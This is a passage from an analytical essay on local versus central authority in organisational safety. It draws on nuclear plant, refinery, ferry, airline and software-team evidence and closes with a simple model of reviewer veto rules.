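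It is also unclear how good some of the records were. Roberts proposed calling an organisation highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not. Dulac and colleagues reply that almost any hazardous organisation still in business would pass this test, and that researchers should compare accident rates for a given amount of activity. They say the rate for carrier landings is relatively high, but give no figure. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* reports that the US Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015, but these totals aren't adjusted for how much the Navy flew each year. Engineers also redesigned both the aircraft and the decks over those six decades, so we can't tell from the totals how much the sailors' authority contributed to the improvement.

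### How the researchers have replied

La Porte had answered earlier critics in 1994, after the political scientist Scott Sagan contrasted the Berkeley group with Perrow in *The Limits of Safety*, a book about near misses with nuclear weapons. La Porte denied that the two were rivals and said his group's research continued Perrow's. Perrow, however, suspected that the researchers had grown too close to the organisations that hosted them. Bourrier defends the method, arguing that somebody has to watch ordinary work because people who study only accident reports never see how workers keep things running on a normal day.

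She also points out that the group never intended its cases as a sample. This is a good defence of the limited claim that strict hierarchy and local authority can exist together, since a single well-described carrier is enough to show that. It does not support the stronger claims that local authority kept the carriers safe, or that another organisation would have fewer accidents if it adopted the same rules. To support either of those, researchers would have to compare organisations that give their operators different amounts of authority, including some with poor safety records.

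Roberts largely concedes the point. She writes that most research on high reliability still begins by picking organisations that the researchers believe are reliable, or ought to be. She adds that her own group studied only parts of larger organisations and knew little about their history, so it probably missed practices that no longer served any purpose. She illustrates this with a story, which she calls apocryphal, about a US Army officer inspecting an artillery crew on the eve of the Second World War. Each time the gun fired, one soldier stood to the side with his arm stretched out and his fist clenched, and nobody could say why. Eventually a veteran of the previous war explained that the pose was left over from when a soldier had to hold the horses.

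## Do workplaces with more local autonomy have fewer accidents?

On the whole, studies comparing workplaces have found that workers with more control over their own jobs get hurt less often. This finding has turned up in enough places to take seriously. But most of the evidence comes from comparing workplaces as they were, without changing how much control workers had, and it concerns injuries to workers much more than disasters.

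The usual term in this research, "autonomy", also means different things in different studies. It can mean a mining crew managing itself, a machinist deciding when to take a break, or a power company departing from its regulator's template.

### Self-managing crews at the Rushton mine

The most direct test would be to give some crews more authority, leave others as they were, and compare their accidents. A project at Rushton, an underground coal mine in Pennsylvania, came close to this. In 1973 the presidents of the mining company and the United Mine Workers of America agreed to sponsor self-managing crews that would work alongside ordinary ones. A committee of managers and union members ran the project with a team of outside researchers, and they planned for it to last 18 months. The Ford Foundation paid for a separate evaluation, which Paul Goodman led and published as *Assessing organizational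 change* (1979).

Crews in the same mine share an owner and a union, so comparing them avoids many of the differences that distort comparisons between companies. However, the programme aimed to improve safety, raise output and earnings, and broaden skills, so its results could not show the effect of self-management alone.

Small numbers were an even greater problem. Suppose an ordinary crew averages six injuries in 18 months, and self-management cuts the true average to four. A crew whose risk had not changed would still record four or fewer injuries about 29% of the time. With only a few crews, Rushton's accident count could not have settled the question either way. The social scientist Eric Trist reviewed the results for the US government, and most of his report, *A Search Process To Locate An Underground Coal Mine* (1978), is about the search for another mine that might host a demonstration.

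### Nuclear plants after Three Mile Island

Investigators of the Three Mile Island accident found that similar events had happened at other nuclear plants and that the industry had not learned from them. In September 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American plants, therefore required every newly licensed plant to set up a group of five full-time safety engineers who would work at the plant but report to someone outside the chain of command for producing power. The Columbia board recommended similar independence for NASA more than twenty years later.

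*Implementing Externally Induced Innovations* (Marcus, 1988) examined how 13 plants responded. Marcus and his team compared each plant's documents with the NRC's template and interviewed 80 safety review staff. He classed five plants as rule-bound because they followed the template and did little more, and eight as autonomous because they designed their own arrangements. He then compared the unsafe events each plant had reported to the NRC.

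| Average per plant | Rule-bound (5) | Autonomous (8) | Probability of so large a gap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All unsafe events, 1981 | 92.6 | 49.4 | 0.3% |
| All unsafe events, 1982 | 109.2 | 45.3 | under 0.1% |
| Events due to human error, 1982 | 34.0 | 11.1 | under 0.1% |
| Significant events, 1982 | 4.4 | 3.5 | 59% |

The rule-bound plants had three times as many events due to human error as the autonomous plants. The difference did not seem to come from the autonomous plants running less, since both groups generated about 60% of their capacity.

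The interviews suggest how this might have happened. At two plants that had copied the template exactly, the safety engineers worked from a temporary building in the car park and needed visitors' badges to enter the plant. One plant manager pointed to a huge stack of their recommendations and held his thumb and forefinger a quarter of an inch apart to show how many he had acted on. Two other plants had voluntarily set up almost identical groups, and staff there said the engineers' advice was "promptly carried out". Marcus concludes that people accept an arrangement more readily if they have shaped it themselves. The engineers in the car park were as independent as the NRC had asked, so this is worrying for anyone who wants to impose independent oversight on a reluctant organisation.

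The main reason for doubt, also in the table, is that the rule-bound plants already had nearly twice as many unsafe events in 1981, which Marcus treats as the year before the new arrangements took effect. He had expected this, because regulators and managers insist that plants with bad records follow rules to the letter, but they leave plants with good records alone. Marcus describes a vicious cycle in which a poor record leads to less discretion, which leads to another poor record. He suggests that the poor performers would improve with more autonomy but are unlikely to get it.

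But the same figures could appear even if autonomy had no effect on accidents. Competent managers might have fewer accidents and also be more confident about designing their own safety reviews. In that case, relaxing the rules for a badly run plant would not help and might do harm.

The change between the two years gives Marcus some support. If the rule-bound plants had just been unlucky in 1981, the gap should have narrowed in 1982, but it widened. After he allowed for the number of events in 1981, the rule-bound plants still had about 25 more human-error events than the autonomous plants. However, he could not check whether human error itself had become more or less common, because the NRC had changed its definition between the two years. Two of the "autonomous" plants had also only drawn up plans and begun hiring for their groups, so those groups can't have prevented many mistakes. It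 seems more likely that the classification reflected a general difference in how well the plants were run, to which their freedom may have contributed.

This study also concerns a company's autonomy in dealing with its regulator. A plant could have redesigned the NRC's template and still given its control-room operators very little say, so the study is only indirect evidence about autonomy for the people closest to the work.

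### Injury rates in factories and other workplaces

*Overview of the relationship between organizational and workplace factors and injury rates* (Shannon, Mayr and Haines, 1997) reviews ten studies that each compared at least 20 workplaces. The studies were too different to combine into a single figure, so the reviewers only checked whether their results agreed. Injury rates were consistently lower in workplaces that gave workers more power in general matters and in those that delegated safety activities. The same was true where top managers took an active part in health and safety, which suggests that delegation works better when senior people stay involved. The results were mixed on whether disciplining people for safety violations helped.

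This kind of review can show that a pattern recurs, but not how large it is or what causes it. Many of the underlying studies measured management and injuries at the same time. For example, Shannon, Walters and colleagues (*Workplace organizational correlates of lost-time accident rates in manufacturing*, 1996) sent questionnaires to 718 workplaces whose injury claims they already knew. Managers at workplaces with fewer claims were more likely to say that employees took part in decisions. This could be because participation prevents injuries, or because managers trust a workforce that rarely gets hurt.

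Turner, Barling and colleagues (2021) dealt with part of this problem in *Human resource management practices and organizational injury rates* by measuring autonomy first and counting injuries afterwards. Researchers visited small and medium-sized British manufacturers, interviewed managers and shop-floor workers, and assessed each company's hiring, training, appraisal, pay and empowerment practices. For 49 of these companies, they obtained records of injuries reported to the national safety regulator over the next two years. The companies reported 252 injuries, none fatal and about one in seven classed as major.

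The empowerment scale ran from 1 to 4 and covered eight tasks, such as fixing a machine after a minor breakdown, setting up for a new product, dealing with a serious quality problem and choosing the order of work. In the terms used earlier, this is mostly authority to adapt. None of the tasks involves stopping work because of danger.

Companies that scored one point higher on empowerment had a 54% lower injury rate, after the researchers adjusted for company size, the industry's usual injury rate and the other four practices. The standard error gives a range of roughly 33% to 69%. One point is a large difference, since companies typically differed from the average by about two-thirds of a point.

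The study counted injuries afterwards, from official records, which makes this result striking. But in the same statistical model, each extra point of relative pay is associated with an injury rate about 70% higher, and so is each extra point of care in hiring. Both estimates are more than two standard errors from zero, the usual rough test of statistical significance, although the paper treats only the empowerment result as significant. Higher pay is unlikely to cause injuries. Companies with dangerous work may have to pay more, in which case the study's adjustment for industry did not fully capture the danger. The empowerment result could be misleading for a similar reason if companies give operators more freedom where the machines are safer. The study also did not adjust for each company's earlier injuries, so Marcus's cycle could have begun before the study did.

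Even so, Turner and colleagues cite studies of hospitals and of Spanish companies with similar results. They also cite a survey of 86 manufacturers in which those that paid for performance had more injuries. Operators whose pay depends on output might use their freedom to work faster rather than more safely, so the effect of autonomy probably depends on what the employer rewards.

In a newer study, *Human Resource Management Practices and Workplace Safety* (*Group & Organization Management*, 2026), Deng and colleagues used data from 106 ethnographies, researchers' accounts of life in particular workplaces between 1940 and 1999. When they modelled selection, training, information sharing, pay and autonomy together, only autonomy was associated with fewer injuries. They then reread four accounts of workplaces where people had a lot of autonomy but were still often hurt. Uncertainty, physical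 hazards, strained relations between people, and complex tasks recurred in these accounts.

That list is a problem for Perrow's view that complexity is the best reason for local discretion. Deng and colleagues suggest that these conditions make work more volatile and harder to coordinate, and give people more to keep in mind, which weakens the protection autonomy gives. But four cases chosen because they broke the pattern cannot show how often this happens. They also don't show that central control would have been safer, since uncertain and complex work might be dangerous under any arrangement.

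Linda Treiber's doctoral dissertation, *Workplace Organization, Labor Process Control and Occupational Health*, found a similar limit. Control over the work seemed to protect people who did no heavy lifting, but it may have made injuries worse among those who did. Discretion can help workers avoid some dangers, but it doesn't reduce the weight of what they lift.

Autonomy may also matter less than the support people get when they use it. *Safety at Work* (Nahrgang, Morgeson and Hofmann, 2011) is a meta-analysis of how job demands and resources relate to safety. Turner and colleagues count it among the work showing that autonomy benefits safety. But a supportive environment explained the most variation in every industry, while the most important kind of demand varied between industries. This agrees with the carriers' practice of not punishing sailors for mistaken stops.

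Most of this research compares workplaces that already differed. Tests of deliberate changes would be more convincing. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Occupational safety and health interventions* (2025) looked for reviews of such tests and found few systematic reviews, which were narrow in scope and uneven in quality.

### Do software teams need outside approval?

Among the workplaces that have been studied, software teams most resemble AI development teams. They change live systems frequently, and many companies require someone outside the team to approve each change, often a committee called a change advisory board. The alternative is peer review, in which another member of the team checks the work. The team can then release changes on its own authority, but no single person can, because authors cannot approve their own changes.

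DORA is a research programme that surveys software teams about how they work. Its *Streamlining change approval*, which draws on its 2019 survey report, found no evidence linking more formal, external review to a lower change fail rate, the share of changes released to users that cause a failure and need repair. External approval was associated with slower delivery. The 2018 book *Accelerate* reported similar results from the 2014 to 2017 surveys. As quoted in Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*, it found that external approval was associated with longer waits, less frequent releases and slower recovery from failures, and had "no correlation with change fail rate".

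According to Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, organisations with formal external approval were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. This much-repeated figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because DORA's measure of performance includes speed, and waiting for a committee necessarily takes time. The change fail rate is a better measure of safety.

DORA offers two explanations for why boards fail to help. People far removed from a change may not understand its consequences, which is Hayek's point about the man on the spot. Boards also slow teams down, so teams release their changes in large batches, which are riskier. DORA's survey data support the second explanation.

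Batch size complicates the comparison, however. Suppose that each small change has a 2% chance of causing a failure. If a team releases 20 changes separately, 2% of its releases will fail on average. If it releases all 20 together, the chance that the release fails is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%, though the team has made no more mistakes. A board that encourages large batches should therefore raise the failure rate. So "no correlation" might mean that boards catch nothing, or that they catch enough faults to offset the effect of larger batches.

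Marcus's problem also applies here. Both DORA and Octopus Deploy, which sells software for releasing changes, say that companies often add approvals after a run of failures. If approval boards are more common where software is already unreliable, they will look less useful than they are. The surveys also rely on what people report about their own teams, and some respondents presumably resent their approval board, which could bias their answers.

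Other evidence suggests that many boards check very little. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority reviewed about a million changes at financial firms and found that boards had approved more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and that some had not rejected any during 2019 (quoted in sysdesign-wiki, a collection of notes on software design). It is hard to argue that a board that rejects nothing for a year is screening out bad changes, although a high approval rate doesn't prove that a board is useless, because teams may prepare more carefully when they expect questions. NASA's brief top-level launch reviews may have had a similar weakness.

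The research does not support letting teams do as they like. Forrester's *The New Change Management*, based on a separate survey, also found no link between sending every change to a board and fewer failures, but it found a strong link between managing changes well and keeping systems available. DORA recommends peer review backed by automatic tests and monitoring, with extra scrutiny for high-risk changes. It would keep the board for coordinating teams and for decisions that weigh business risk against speed.

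These findings seem to contradict the crane rules, under which anyone may stop a lift but few people may start one. The difference is probably that a team can often withdraw a faulty change if it notices the fault quickly, while nobody can take back a dropped load. The surveys therefore support local approval for small changes that a team can watch and undo. They are weak evidence about an irreversible release, because one catastrophic change would barely affect an average over thousands of routine ones.

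### Why fewer injuries need not mean fewer disasters

The argument for local decisions in complex systems is mainly about disasters, which are too rare to compare in the same way. Suppose centrally run nuclear plants had one disaster per 1,000 years of operation, and plants with more local authority had half as many. Researchers would need about 70 disasters to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference by the usual statistical standard. The United States had 72 licensed plants at the end of 1981. If half were of each kind, it would take more than 1,200 years for that many disasters to occur.

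Researchers count smaller events instead, and hope that these rise and fall with the large ones. Cornelissen and colleagues (2017) note that safety researchers often distinguish incidents, accidents and injuries using Heinrich's pyramid, which shows a few serious accidents on top of many minor ones. Preventing minor accidents would also prevent serious ones if both had the same causes, as when the same loose guardrail produces many stumbles and one fatal fall.

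Accidents in complex systems often have different causes from ordinary workplace injuries. A factory worker who can choose the order of tasks may avoid a crushed hand. That worker bears the risk of the choice and usually sees the result at once. But the engineers who judged Challenger's seals were in no physical danger from them, and the damage built up over years. A company could have an excellent injury record while such a danger grew, and low injury rates reassured managers at BP's Texas City refinery before the 2005 explosion.

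Marcus's study is unusual in counting both minor and serious events at the same plants. The rule-bound plants had three times as many human-error events, but the difference in significant events, which involved serious faults in major safety systems, could have been due to chance. Across the 13 plants, the total number of events rose and fell with the number of human-error events but had no significant correlation with the number of serious ones. Marcus suggests that human errors are early signs of trouble, whereas a significant event means conditions are already much worse. With so few plants and only about four significant events at each, he could have missed a worthwhile effect of autonomy on serious events.

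## When has local discretion helped to cause accidents?

Injury surveys provide little evidence about disasters, so critics of decentralisation rely mainly on individual accidents. They describe local decisions that combined badly, local managers who reduced safety to save money, and small adjustments that added up to a large change over the years. Their accounts are mostly convincing, but the people using their discretion were often managers, designers or committees rather than operators.

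### Separate decisions that combined badly

In March 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. Water flooded the car deck, and the ship capsized within minutes, killing 193 people. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen (1997) traced the accident to decisions in six areas of work, rather than to whoever should have closed the doors. The first two columns of the table follow his diagram, and the third adds an inference about what each group would have needed to know.

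| Who decided | What they did | What they could not easily see |
|---|---|---|
| Ship designers and shipyard | Analysed the ship's stability; added heavy equipment | How heavily others would load the ship |
| Harbour designers | Designed the berths at Calais and Zeebrugge | Which ships would move between the two ports |
| Truck companies | Routinely sent overloaded trucks | How much stability the ship had to spare |
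| Passenger managers | Let too many people aboard | The extra weight of trucks and equipment |
| Traffic schedulers | Moved the Herald to Zeebrugge | How the crew would have to change its docking routine |
| Captain and crew | Took shortcuts under time pressure | How far other people had reduced the safety margin |

The extra weight made the ship less stable, while the new berth and the time pressure made docking more dangerous. Rasmussen argues that people rarely notice such combinations because a well-designed system has several defences, and weakening one usually has no visible effect. Whether a crew's shortcut is safe therefore depends on what people elsewhere have done to the other defences. People busy with their own part of the work are unlikely to see the whole pattern, although an investigator can trace it afterwards.

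Leveson and colleagues use the ferry to argue that each local decision may be correct in its own context and still contribute to an accident. That fits the decisions about the berths and the transfer to Zeebrugge, but it doesn't excuse the overloading, because the people responsible didn't need a view of the whole system to know that a ferry can carry only so much.

Central control by the ferry company would also have solved only part of the problem, because the company did not control the truck companies or harbours. Someone needed to recheck the ship's stability and docking routine whenever another group changed something. A coordinator could do this without taking away a captain's power to refuse to sail. In fact, some of the time pressure on the crew came from the managers who ran the ferry's operations.

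### Texas City and the cost of safety

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's oil refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a tower with flammable liquid while restarting a unit. The liquid escaped through a vent stack and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. All the dead were contractors working in or near temporary trailers, some of which BP had placed 121 feet (37 m) from the vent system.

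At the agency's urging, BP appointed the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually known as the Baker panel after its chairman, former US Secretary of State James Baker. The panel examined all five of BP's American refineries and found that BP's "decentralized management system and entrepreneurial culture" had given refinery managers wide discretion without clearly defining what they had to do about process safety (preventing fires, explosions and dangerous leaks).

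BP's board delegated responsibility to the chief executive, who delegated it to the head of refining, and so on down to the manager of each refinery. Each person monitored the one below, with few independent checks. BP gave refinery managers fairly clear targets for profit and production, but only a general goal for safety, "no accidents, no harm to people". Through 2005, the only safety measures in a refinery's business plan were two injury rates. A manager who cut inspections could see the saving within a year, but the harm might take many years to appear.

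According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's investigation, Amoco, which owned the refinery before merging with BP in 1999, had a central process safety group that issued detailed standards and reported to a senior vice president. After the merger, BP split these functions across the company, which saved money but weakened them. One bonus scheme at Texas City gave cost a weight of 50% and safety 10%, and in 2003–2004 it measured safety only by the injury rate. In 2002 BP's engineers proposed connecting the vent system to a flare, which would have burned off escaping vapour, but the company chose a cheaper option.

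After accidents in 2000 at BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland, Britain's Health and Safety Executive had also warned the company that its decentralised management had hindered a consistent strategy for preventing major accidents. BP's own task force found that cost pressure had discouraged staff from asking the right questions until they stopped asking.

Refinery managers did not create the cost pressure by themselves, so the case against local discretion is weaker than it looks. BP aimed to cut budgets by 25% in 1999 and by another 25% in 2005. Process Engineering's *Cost cutting BP bosses blamed for Texas City disaster* (2007) reports that investigators found BP executives had instigated major cuts without assessing their effect on safety. BP disputed that the cuts had harmed safety. According to EHS Today's *CSB*, a company spokesman noted that BP's own investigation had not identified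 budget decisions as a root cause.

The Baker panel did not settle this dispute. BP had not asked it to investigate the causes of the explosion, and it could not determine whether the company had ever deliberately withheld safety money to cut costs. But it criticised head office for overloading refinery staff with new initiatives. Head office seems to have demanded savings while leaving local managers to work out how to keep the refineries safe.

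BP also decentralised decisions only to managers well above the operators. Many workers, particularly at Texas City, Toledo and Whiting, told the panel that junior managers often ignored or played down their concerns about process safety. A refinery manager with a budget to meet may seem local to executives in London but still be some distance from the people running the equipment. The evidence from Texas City therefore counts more against giving discretion to local managers than against giving it to operators.

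The same company structure also allowed a much better refinery, Cherry Point in Washington State. There, 95% of employees surveyed said that their refinery encouraged people to raise process safety concerns, compared with 72% at Texas City and 67% at Toledo. Cherry Point's safety committee had 60 volunteers, including ordinary workers and contractors, and a budget of $750,000. But the refinery was smaller and simpler than Texas City, and its good culture appeared to go back many years. The panel also found overconfidence at Cherry Point and occasional hostility towards head office, including towards its efforts to identify hazards.

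In *How do organizational structures impact operational safety?*, Monteiro, Hopkins and Frutuoso e Melo use BP and other examples to argue for more centralised safety decisions. They accept that decentralised companies can be safe, but think it is more likely in such companies that some manager will at some point make a careless choice between production and safety. They favour having each site's safety manager report to a central head of safety instead of to the site's boss.

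The number of decision-makers is not enough to support their argument. Suppose each of five refinery managers has an independent 10% chance of making a disastrous choice. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. A single central manager with the same 10% chance would make a disastrous choice less often, but it would endanger all five refineries. The expected number of endangered refineries is 0.5 either way.

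Centralising therefore helps only if the central staff judge better, perhaps because they know more or because they have no production target. BP's experience gives some support to the second reason. But Monteiro and colleagues chose the oil company in their main case study because its safety function was highly decentralised, so the case can show how decentralisation goes wrong but not how often a centralised company would do better.

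### How work drifts towards danger

Cost pressure can make work more dangerous even when nobody obviously chooses between money and safety. Rasmussen pictures the way people work as a point moving within three boundaries. The company goes bankrupt if the point crosses the first, the workload becomes unacceptable if it crosses the second, and an accident may occur if it crosses the third. People constantly vary how they do their jobs as conditions change. Managers push for efficiency, workers look for easier methods, and both pressures tend to move the work towards the third boundary.

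Even a slight bias can take a team to the edge. Suppose a team starts 20 steps away, and each week has a 55% chance of moving one step closer and a 45% chance of moving one step back. It gets closer by an average of a tenth of a step a week, so it will take an average of 200 weeks, or just under four years, to reach the edge. Almost half the weekly changes will have made the work safer, so the people involved might easily miss the trend.

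Rasmussen doubted that wider safety margins would be enough, because people tend to adapt and use them up. He thought safety campaigns could counter this tendency, but only while they continued. He also did not expect people to follow instructions exactly, and pointed out that civil servants can strike by doing precisely what the rules require. He preferred to make the limits of safe operation visible and let people practise working near them.

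In *Why we need new accident models*, Dekker suggests that drift can feel safe because people find out quickly whether a change has saved time or money, but can't easily measure how much safety they have given up. He thinks this imbalance contributes to what Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance. He adds that a better reporting system may not help, because people don't report what they regard as ordinary work.

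His example is Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed into the Pacific in January 2000, killing all 88 people on board. A nut that travelled along a screw controlled the angle of the aircraft's horizontal tail. If mechanics did not grease the screw enough, the nut's thread would wear away. On Flight 261 the thread failed and the pilots lost control. The table shows how the maintenance intervals had grown.

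| Date | Flight hours between greasings | Flight hours between wear checks |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's early advice, 1960s | 300–350 | 3,600 |
| 1985 | 700 | 5,000 |
| 1987 | 1,000 | No change |
| 1988 | No change | 6,400 |
| 1991 | 1,200 | No change |
| 1994 | 1,600 | No change |
| 1996 | About 2,550 | 9,550 |

After 1985, no single change lengthened the greasing interval by more than about 60%, but together the changes more than tripled it. In 1997 mechanics measured wear on the accident aircraft at exactly the permitted limit of 0.040 inch. The airline returned the aircraft to service after another check gave a better result. It did not require mechanics to record these measurements, so nobody could track how fast the parts were wearing.

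Dekker may be right that nobody broke a rule by extending the intervals, but an ordinary maintenance lapse may have contributed to the accident as well as the gradual drift. Investigators found no evidence on the recovered screw that anyone had greased it adequately at the previous service, and it might have gone more than 5,000 hours without fresh grease.

Flight 261 is also an imperfect example of the dangers of local discretion. Committees of regulators, manufacturers and airlines shaped the maintenance guidance, and the regulator agreed to the longer intervals between wear checks. Dekker calls these decisions local because each group relied on limited information and dealt with its immediate problem. But mechanics did not make them alone, and outside approval did not prevent the drift.

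The drift model is easier to apply after an accident than before one. Rasmussen gives no general way to measure how close an organisation is to an accident, and an airline that lengthened its maintenance intervals without a crash would probably not be cited as an example of drift. The model seems more useful as a reason to keep measuring wear, workload and safety margins than as a way to predict which organisation will have an accident next.

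### Leveson's alternative

Nancy Leveson's approach treats safety as a property of a whole system. An engineer can test whether a valve is reliable, but cannot say whether it is safe without knowing what it connects to. Leveson and colleagues give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose legs produced a brief false signal as they unfolded. Its software treated the signal as a landing and shut off the engines while the craft was still descending. The legs and the software both worked as specified, but the designers had not considered how they would interact.

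Leveson and colleagues therefore treat safety as a problem of control. People responsible for the whole system set limits on what its parts may do, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. Each level, from government down through managers to operators, enforces limits on the level below and receives reports on whether those limits are being kept. Equipment, training and shared values can also keep people within limits, so control need not mean military discipline.

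In this theory, a controller is any person or machine that keeps a process within its limits. Controllers act on their picture of the process, which may be wrong, so they need feedback to correct it. The tower at Texas City is one example, and the same four parts apply to the managers above it.

| | At the tower | In the company |
|---|---|---|
| **Limit** | The liquid must stay below a safe height | The refinery must not have a major fire or explosion |
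| **Controller** | The control-room operator | BP's senior managers |
| **Picture of the process** | The liquid level is falling | Safety is improving |
| **Feedback** | A misleading level gauge and a silent alarm | Better injury rates |

According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, workers pumped liquid into the 170-foot (52 m) tower for more than three hours without letting any out. This broke the written start-up procedure, but the procedures were out of date and did not deal with recurring problems, so operators had come to believe they could alter them. The gauge showed the level falling, the high-level alarm failed, and the control-room display did not clearly show that far more liquid was going in than coming out.

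More authority to stop would not have helped an operator who saw no reason to stop, but a working gauge, a clearer display or an automatic cut-off might have. Staff had reported the faulty gauge before the restart, so the people who could have delayed it had a warning, but the refinery started the unit anyway.

The senior managers' feedback was poor for a different reason. Injury rates were accurate, but they were a poor guide to the risk of an explosion. Rasmussen had written in 1997 that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel." But bad feedback does not fully excuse BP's managers, because executives in London had received a 2002 study that reported more than 80 hydrocarbon leaks at the refinery in two years and warned of a possible major accident. Leveson's approach can identify what information managers need, but it can't make them act on it.

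Leveson and colleagues accept that operators must sometimes decide for themselves, but object to letting them do so without information about the rest of the system. Two people who control the same process may each assume that the other has acted, or they may act in conflicting ways. An organisation can separate the parts of the system, as in air traffic control, and can also train people in emergency responses that experts worked out beforehand. If something happens that nobody planned for, operators may still have to break a procedure, and they will need to know how their action could affect other parts of the system.

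Central rules are not enough if nobody checks whether staff follow them. *Striving for safety* (Flach, Carroll and colleagues, 2015) describes a study of 36 fast-food restaurants, 25 of which used a floor cleaner that works only in cold water. The companies generally told their managers this, but 62% of the employees using the cleaner said they mixed it with warm or hot water, probably because most people think hot water cleans better. Staff mopped mainly at night, when managers were usually not there to see the mistake. The study's recommendations included a dispenser that supplied only cold water.

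In this case the people closest to the work were wrong and the distant company was right, but the company's instruction had little effect without feedback. The dispenser would enforce the limit without anyone having to watch the staff. Enforcing a fixed limit this way is easier for a bucket of water than for a refinery, where the limit may be wrong in a situation its designers did not foresee.

The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme gives some support to firm central limits. It deals only with keeping submarines watertight and able to recover from flooding. Leveson and colleagues report that in 45 years the programme had lost no submarine to hull failure, but they warn that other organisations may not be able to copy it, because the Navy has no competitors and flooding is always disastrous for its mission. Their example is also open to the objection they make to research on high-reliability organisations,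 because they chose a programme that had succeeded. Leveson also sat on the Baker panel, so the panel's criticism of decentralisation is not entirely independent support for her views.

Rasmussen was less confident about detailed rules from above. He thought they suited a stable society better than one with fast-changing technology, and noted that American regulators typically needed six to ten years to write them. He saw advantages in laws that set a goal and left the details to people who knew the workplace. But setting a goal and leaving the details to others can fail, as it did at BP's refineries. BP had the goal "No accidents, no harm to people" but did not measure whether its refineries were getting better at preventing explosions.

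### Does this rescue the argument for local decisions?

Supporters of decentralisation can reply that none of these accidents is a fair test, because the people who had discretion lacked shared limits, information about the rest of the system, or independent oversight. On this view, correcting those faults would make local discretion safe.

The reply works fairly well for the ferry, where a group that knew about the other changes could have recognised the danger. It also works for much of what went wrong at BP, and the company's Carson refinery in California provides some positive evidence for it. Most workers whom the Baker panel interviewed there believed they could stop a job for safety reasons without getting into trouble. Government inspectors might also visit almost every day, and many employees thought this scrutiny made the refinery safer, a view the panel did not dispute. Carson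 still had safety problems, and interviews about attitudes can't show how many accidents it avoided, but its example suggests that local authority and close outside supervision can coexist.

Flight 261 is a harder case for the reply. The airline had limits on maintenance intervals, the industry had committees to share information, and a regulator supervised both. But the intervals kept growing, each a little longer than the last. A regulator who compared each proposal only with the previous interval could keep approving small increases. To prevent this, an overseer would have had to compare each proposal with the original 300 hours and ask for measurements of wear.

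The reply also risks becoming impossible to refute. After almost any accident, an investigator can find a missing limit or a message that someone did not receive. A supporter of central control could make the same excuse, that the centre would have decided well with better information. The reply can be tested only if an organisation states beforehand which limits and checks it considers sufficient, and then records what happens.

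The reply narrows the argument for local decisions more than it defends it. Operators may still notice dangers that people at a distant centre miss, and nothing in these cases suggests that operators should have less power to stop dangerous work. But local knowledge does not justify letting people relax a safety limit when they benefit from the savings, or when the harm may appear in a part of the system they cannot see.

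Giving those decisions to BP's head office would not necessarily have been safer, because its executives were also under cost pressure and some of them were creating it. A safer arrangement would have put the limits under the control of people with no budget or production target to meet, much as the Columbia board recommended for NASA. Those people would still have needed the refinery's operators to tell them that the gauge was broken.

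## Which decisions should be local, and which should not?

The accidents at BP and on the Zeebrugge ferry suggest that people with targets to meet should not control safety limits. They don't show how many people should be able to stop an operation, or how far operators should go in adapting it. Two small mathematical models can make these questions more precise. In one, five reviewers decide whether to launch. In the other, two sites adjust their own work, and each adjustment affects the other site. The numbers are invented and don't describe any real organisation, but the models show which facts the answers depend on.

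### Five reviewers and one launch

Suppose five reviewers judge whether a launch is safe. Each approves an unsafe launch, meaning one that would end in disaster, with probability 0.2, and rejects a safe one with probability 0.1. Their mistakes are independent, so one reviewer's error doesn't make another's more likely.

If any one reviewer can stop the launch, an unsafe launch goes ahead only when all five miss the danger, which happens about 1 time in 3,000 (0.2⁵). But a safe launch also needs all five to approve, so the reviewers stop about 41% of safe launches (1 − 0.9⁵). If instead any one reviewer can order the launch, about 67% of unsafe launches go ahead (1 − 0.8⁵), and the reviewers stop only 0.001% of safe ones (0.1⁵).

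| Rule | Chance that an unsafe launch goes ahead | Chance of stopping a safe launch |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides alone | 20% | 10% |
| Any one of five can stop it | 0.032% | 41% |
| Any two of five can stop it | 0.67% | 8.1% |
| A majority of five decides | 5.8% | 0.86% |
| Any one of five can launch | 67% | 0.001% |

The reviewers are equally good in every row, so the differences come entirely from the rule.

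In a classic paper on duplication in government, quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), the political scientist Martin Landau wrote that reliability grows geometrically when redundancy grows only arithmetically. Here, each extra veto cuts the chance of an unsafe launch to a fifth of what it was, but it also stops more safe launches. In *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, Heimann (1993) extended Landau's work to count both kinds of error and applied the theory to NASA before and after the accident.

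The best rule depends on what the errors cost. Let *L* be the cost of a disaster and *D* the cost of stopping a safe launch, and suppose that 1 planned launch in 20 is unsafe. Compared with a rule that needs two reviewers to stop a launch, a single veto prevents a further 0.64 in every 100 unsafe launches but stops a further 33 in every 100 safe ones. The single veto is better if

0.05 × 0.0064 × *L* > 0.95 × 0.328 × *D*,

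which means that a disaster must be at least 970 times as costly as a needless stop. If it is between about 27 and 970 times as costly, the two-person rule is best, and if the two costs are closer than that, a majority vote is.

So even if losing a shuttle is a thousand times worse than a day's delay, a single veto is only just the best rule. However, this result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If each reviewer wrongly rejected 1% of safe launches instead of 10%, a single veto would be best as long as losing a shuttle was at least about 140 times worse than a day's delay. This helps explain why an aircraft carrier can let any sailor on deck halt flying, since false alarms there are probably uncommon and do little harm.

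The harm from wrongly going ahead and the harm from wrongly holding back can also be much closer in size. Heimann's *The control of the use of beneficial but potentially dangerous technologies* compares NASA with the US Food and Drug Administration, particularly its handling of new AIDS drugs. Politicians told both agencies to prevent major accidents without holding back important technology. Wrongly rejecting a good drug for a fatal disease also leads to deaths, so giving every reviewer a veto over such drugs would be hard to defend.

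### Why economists favoured the opposite rule

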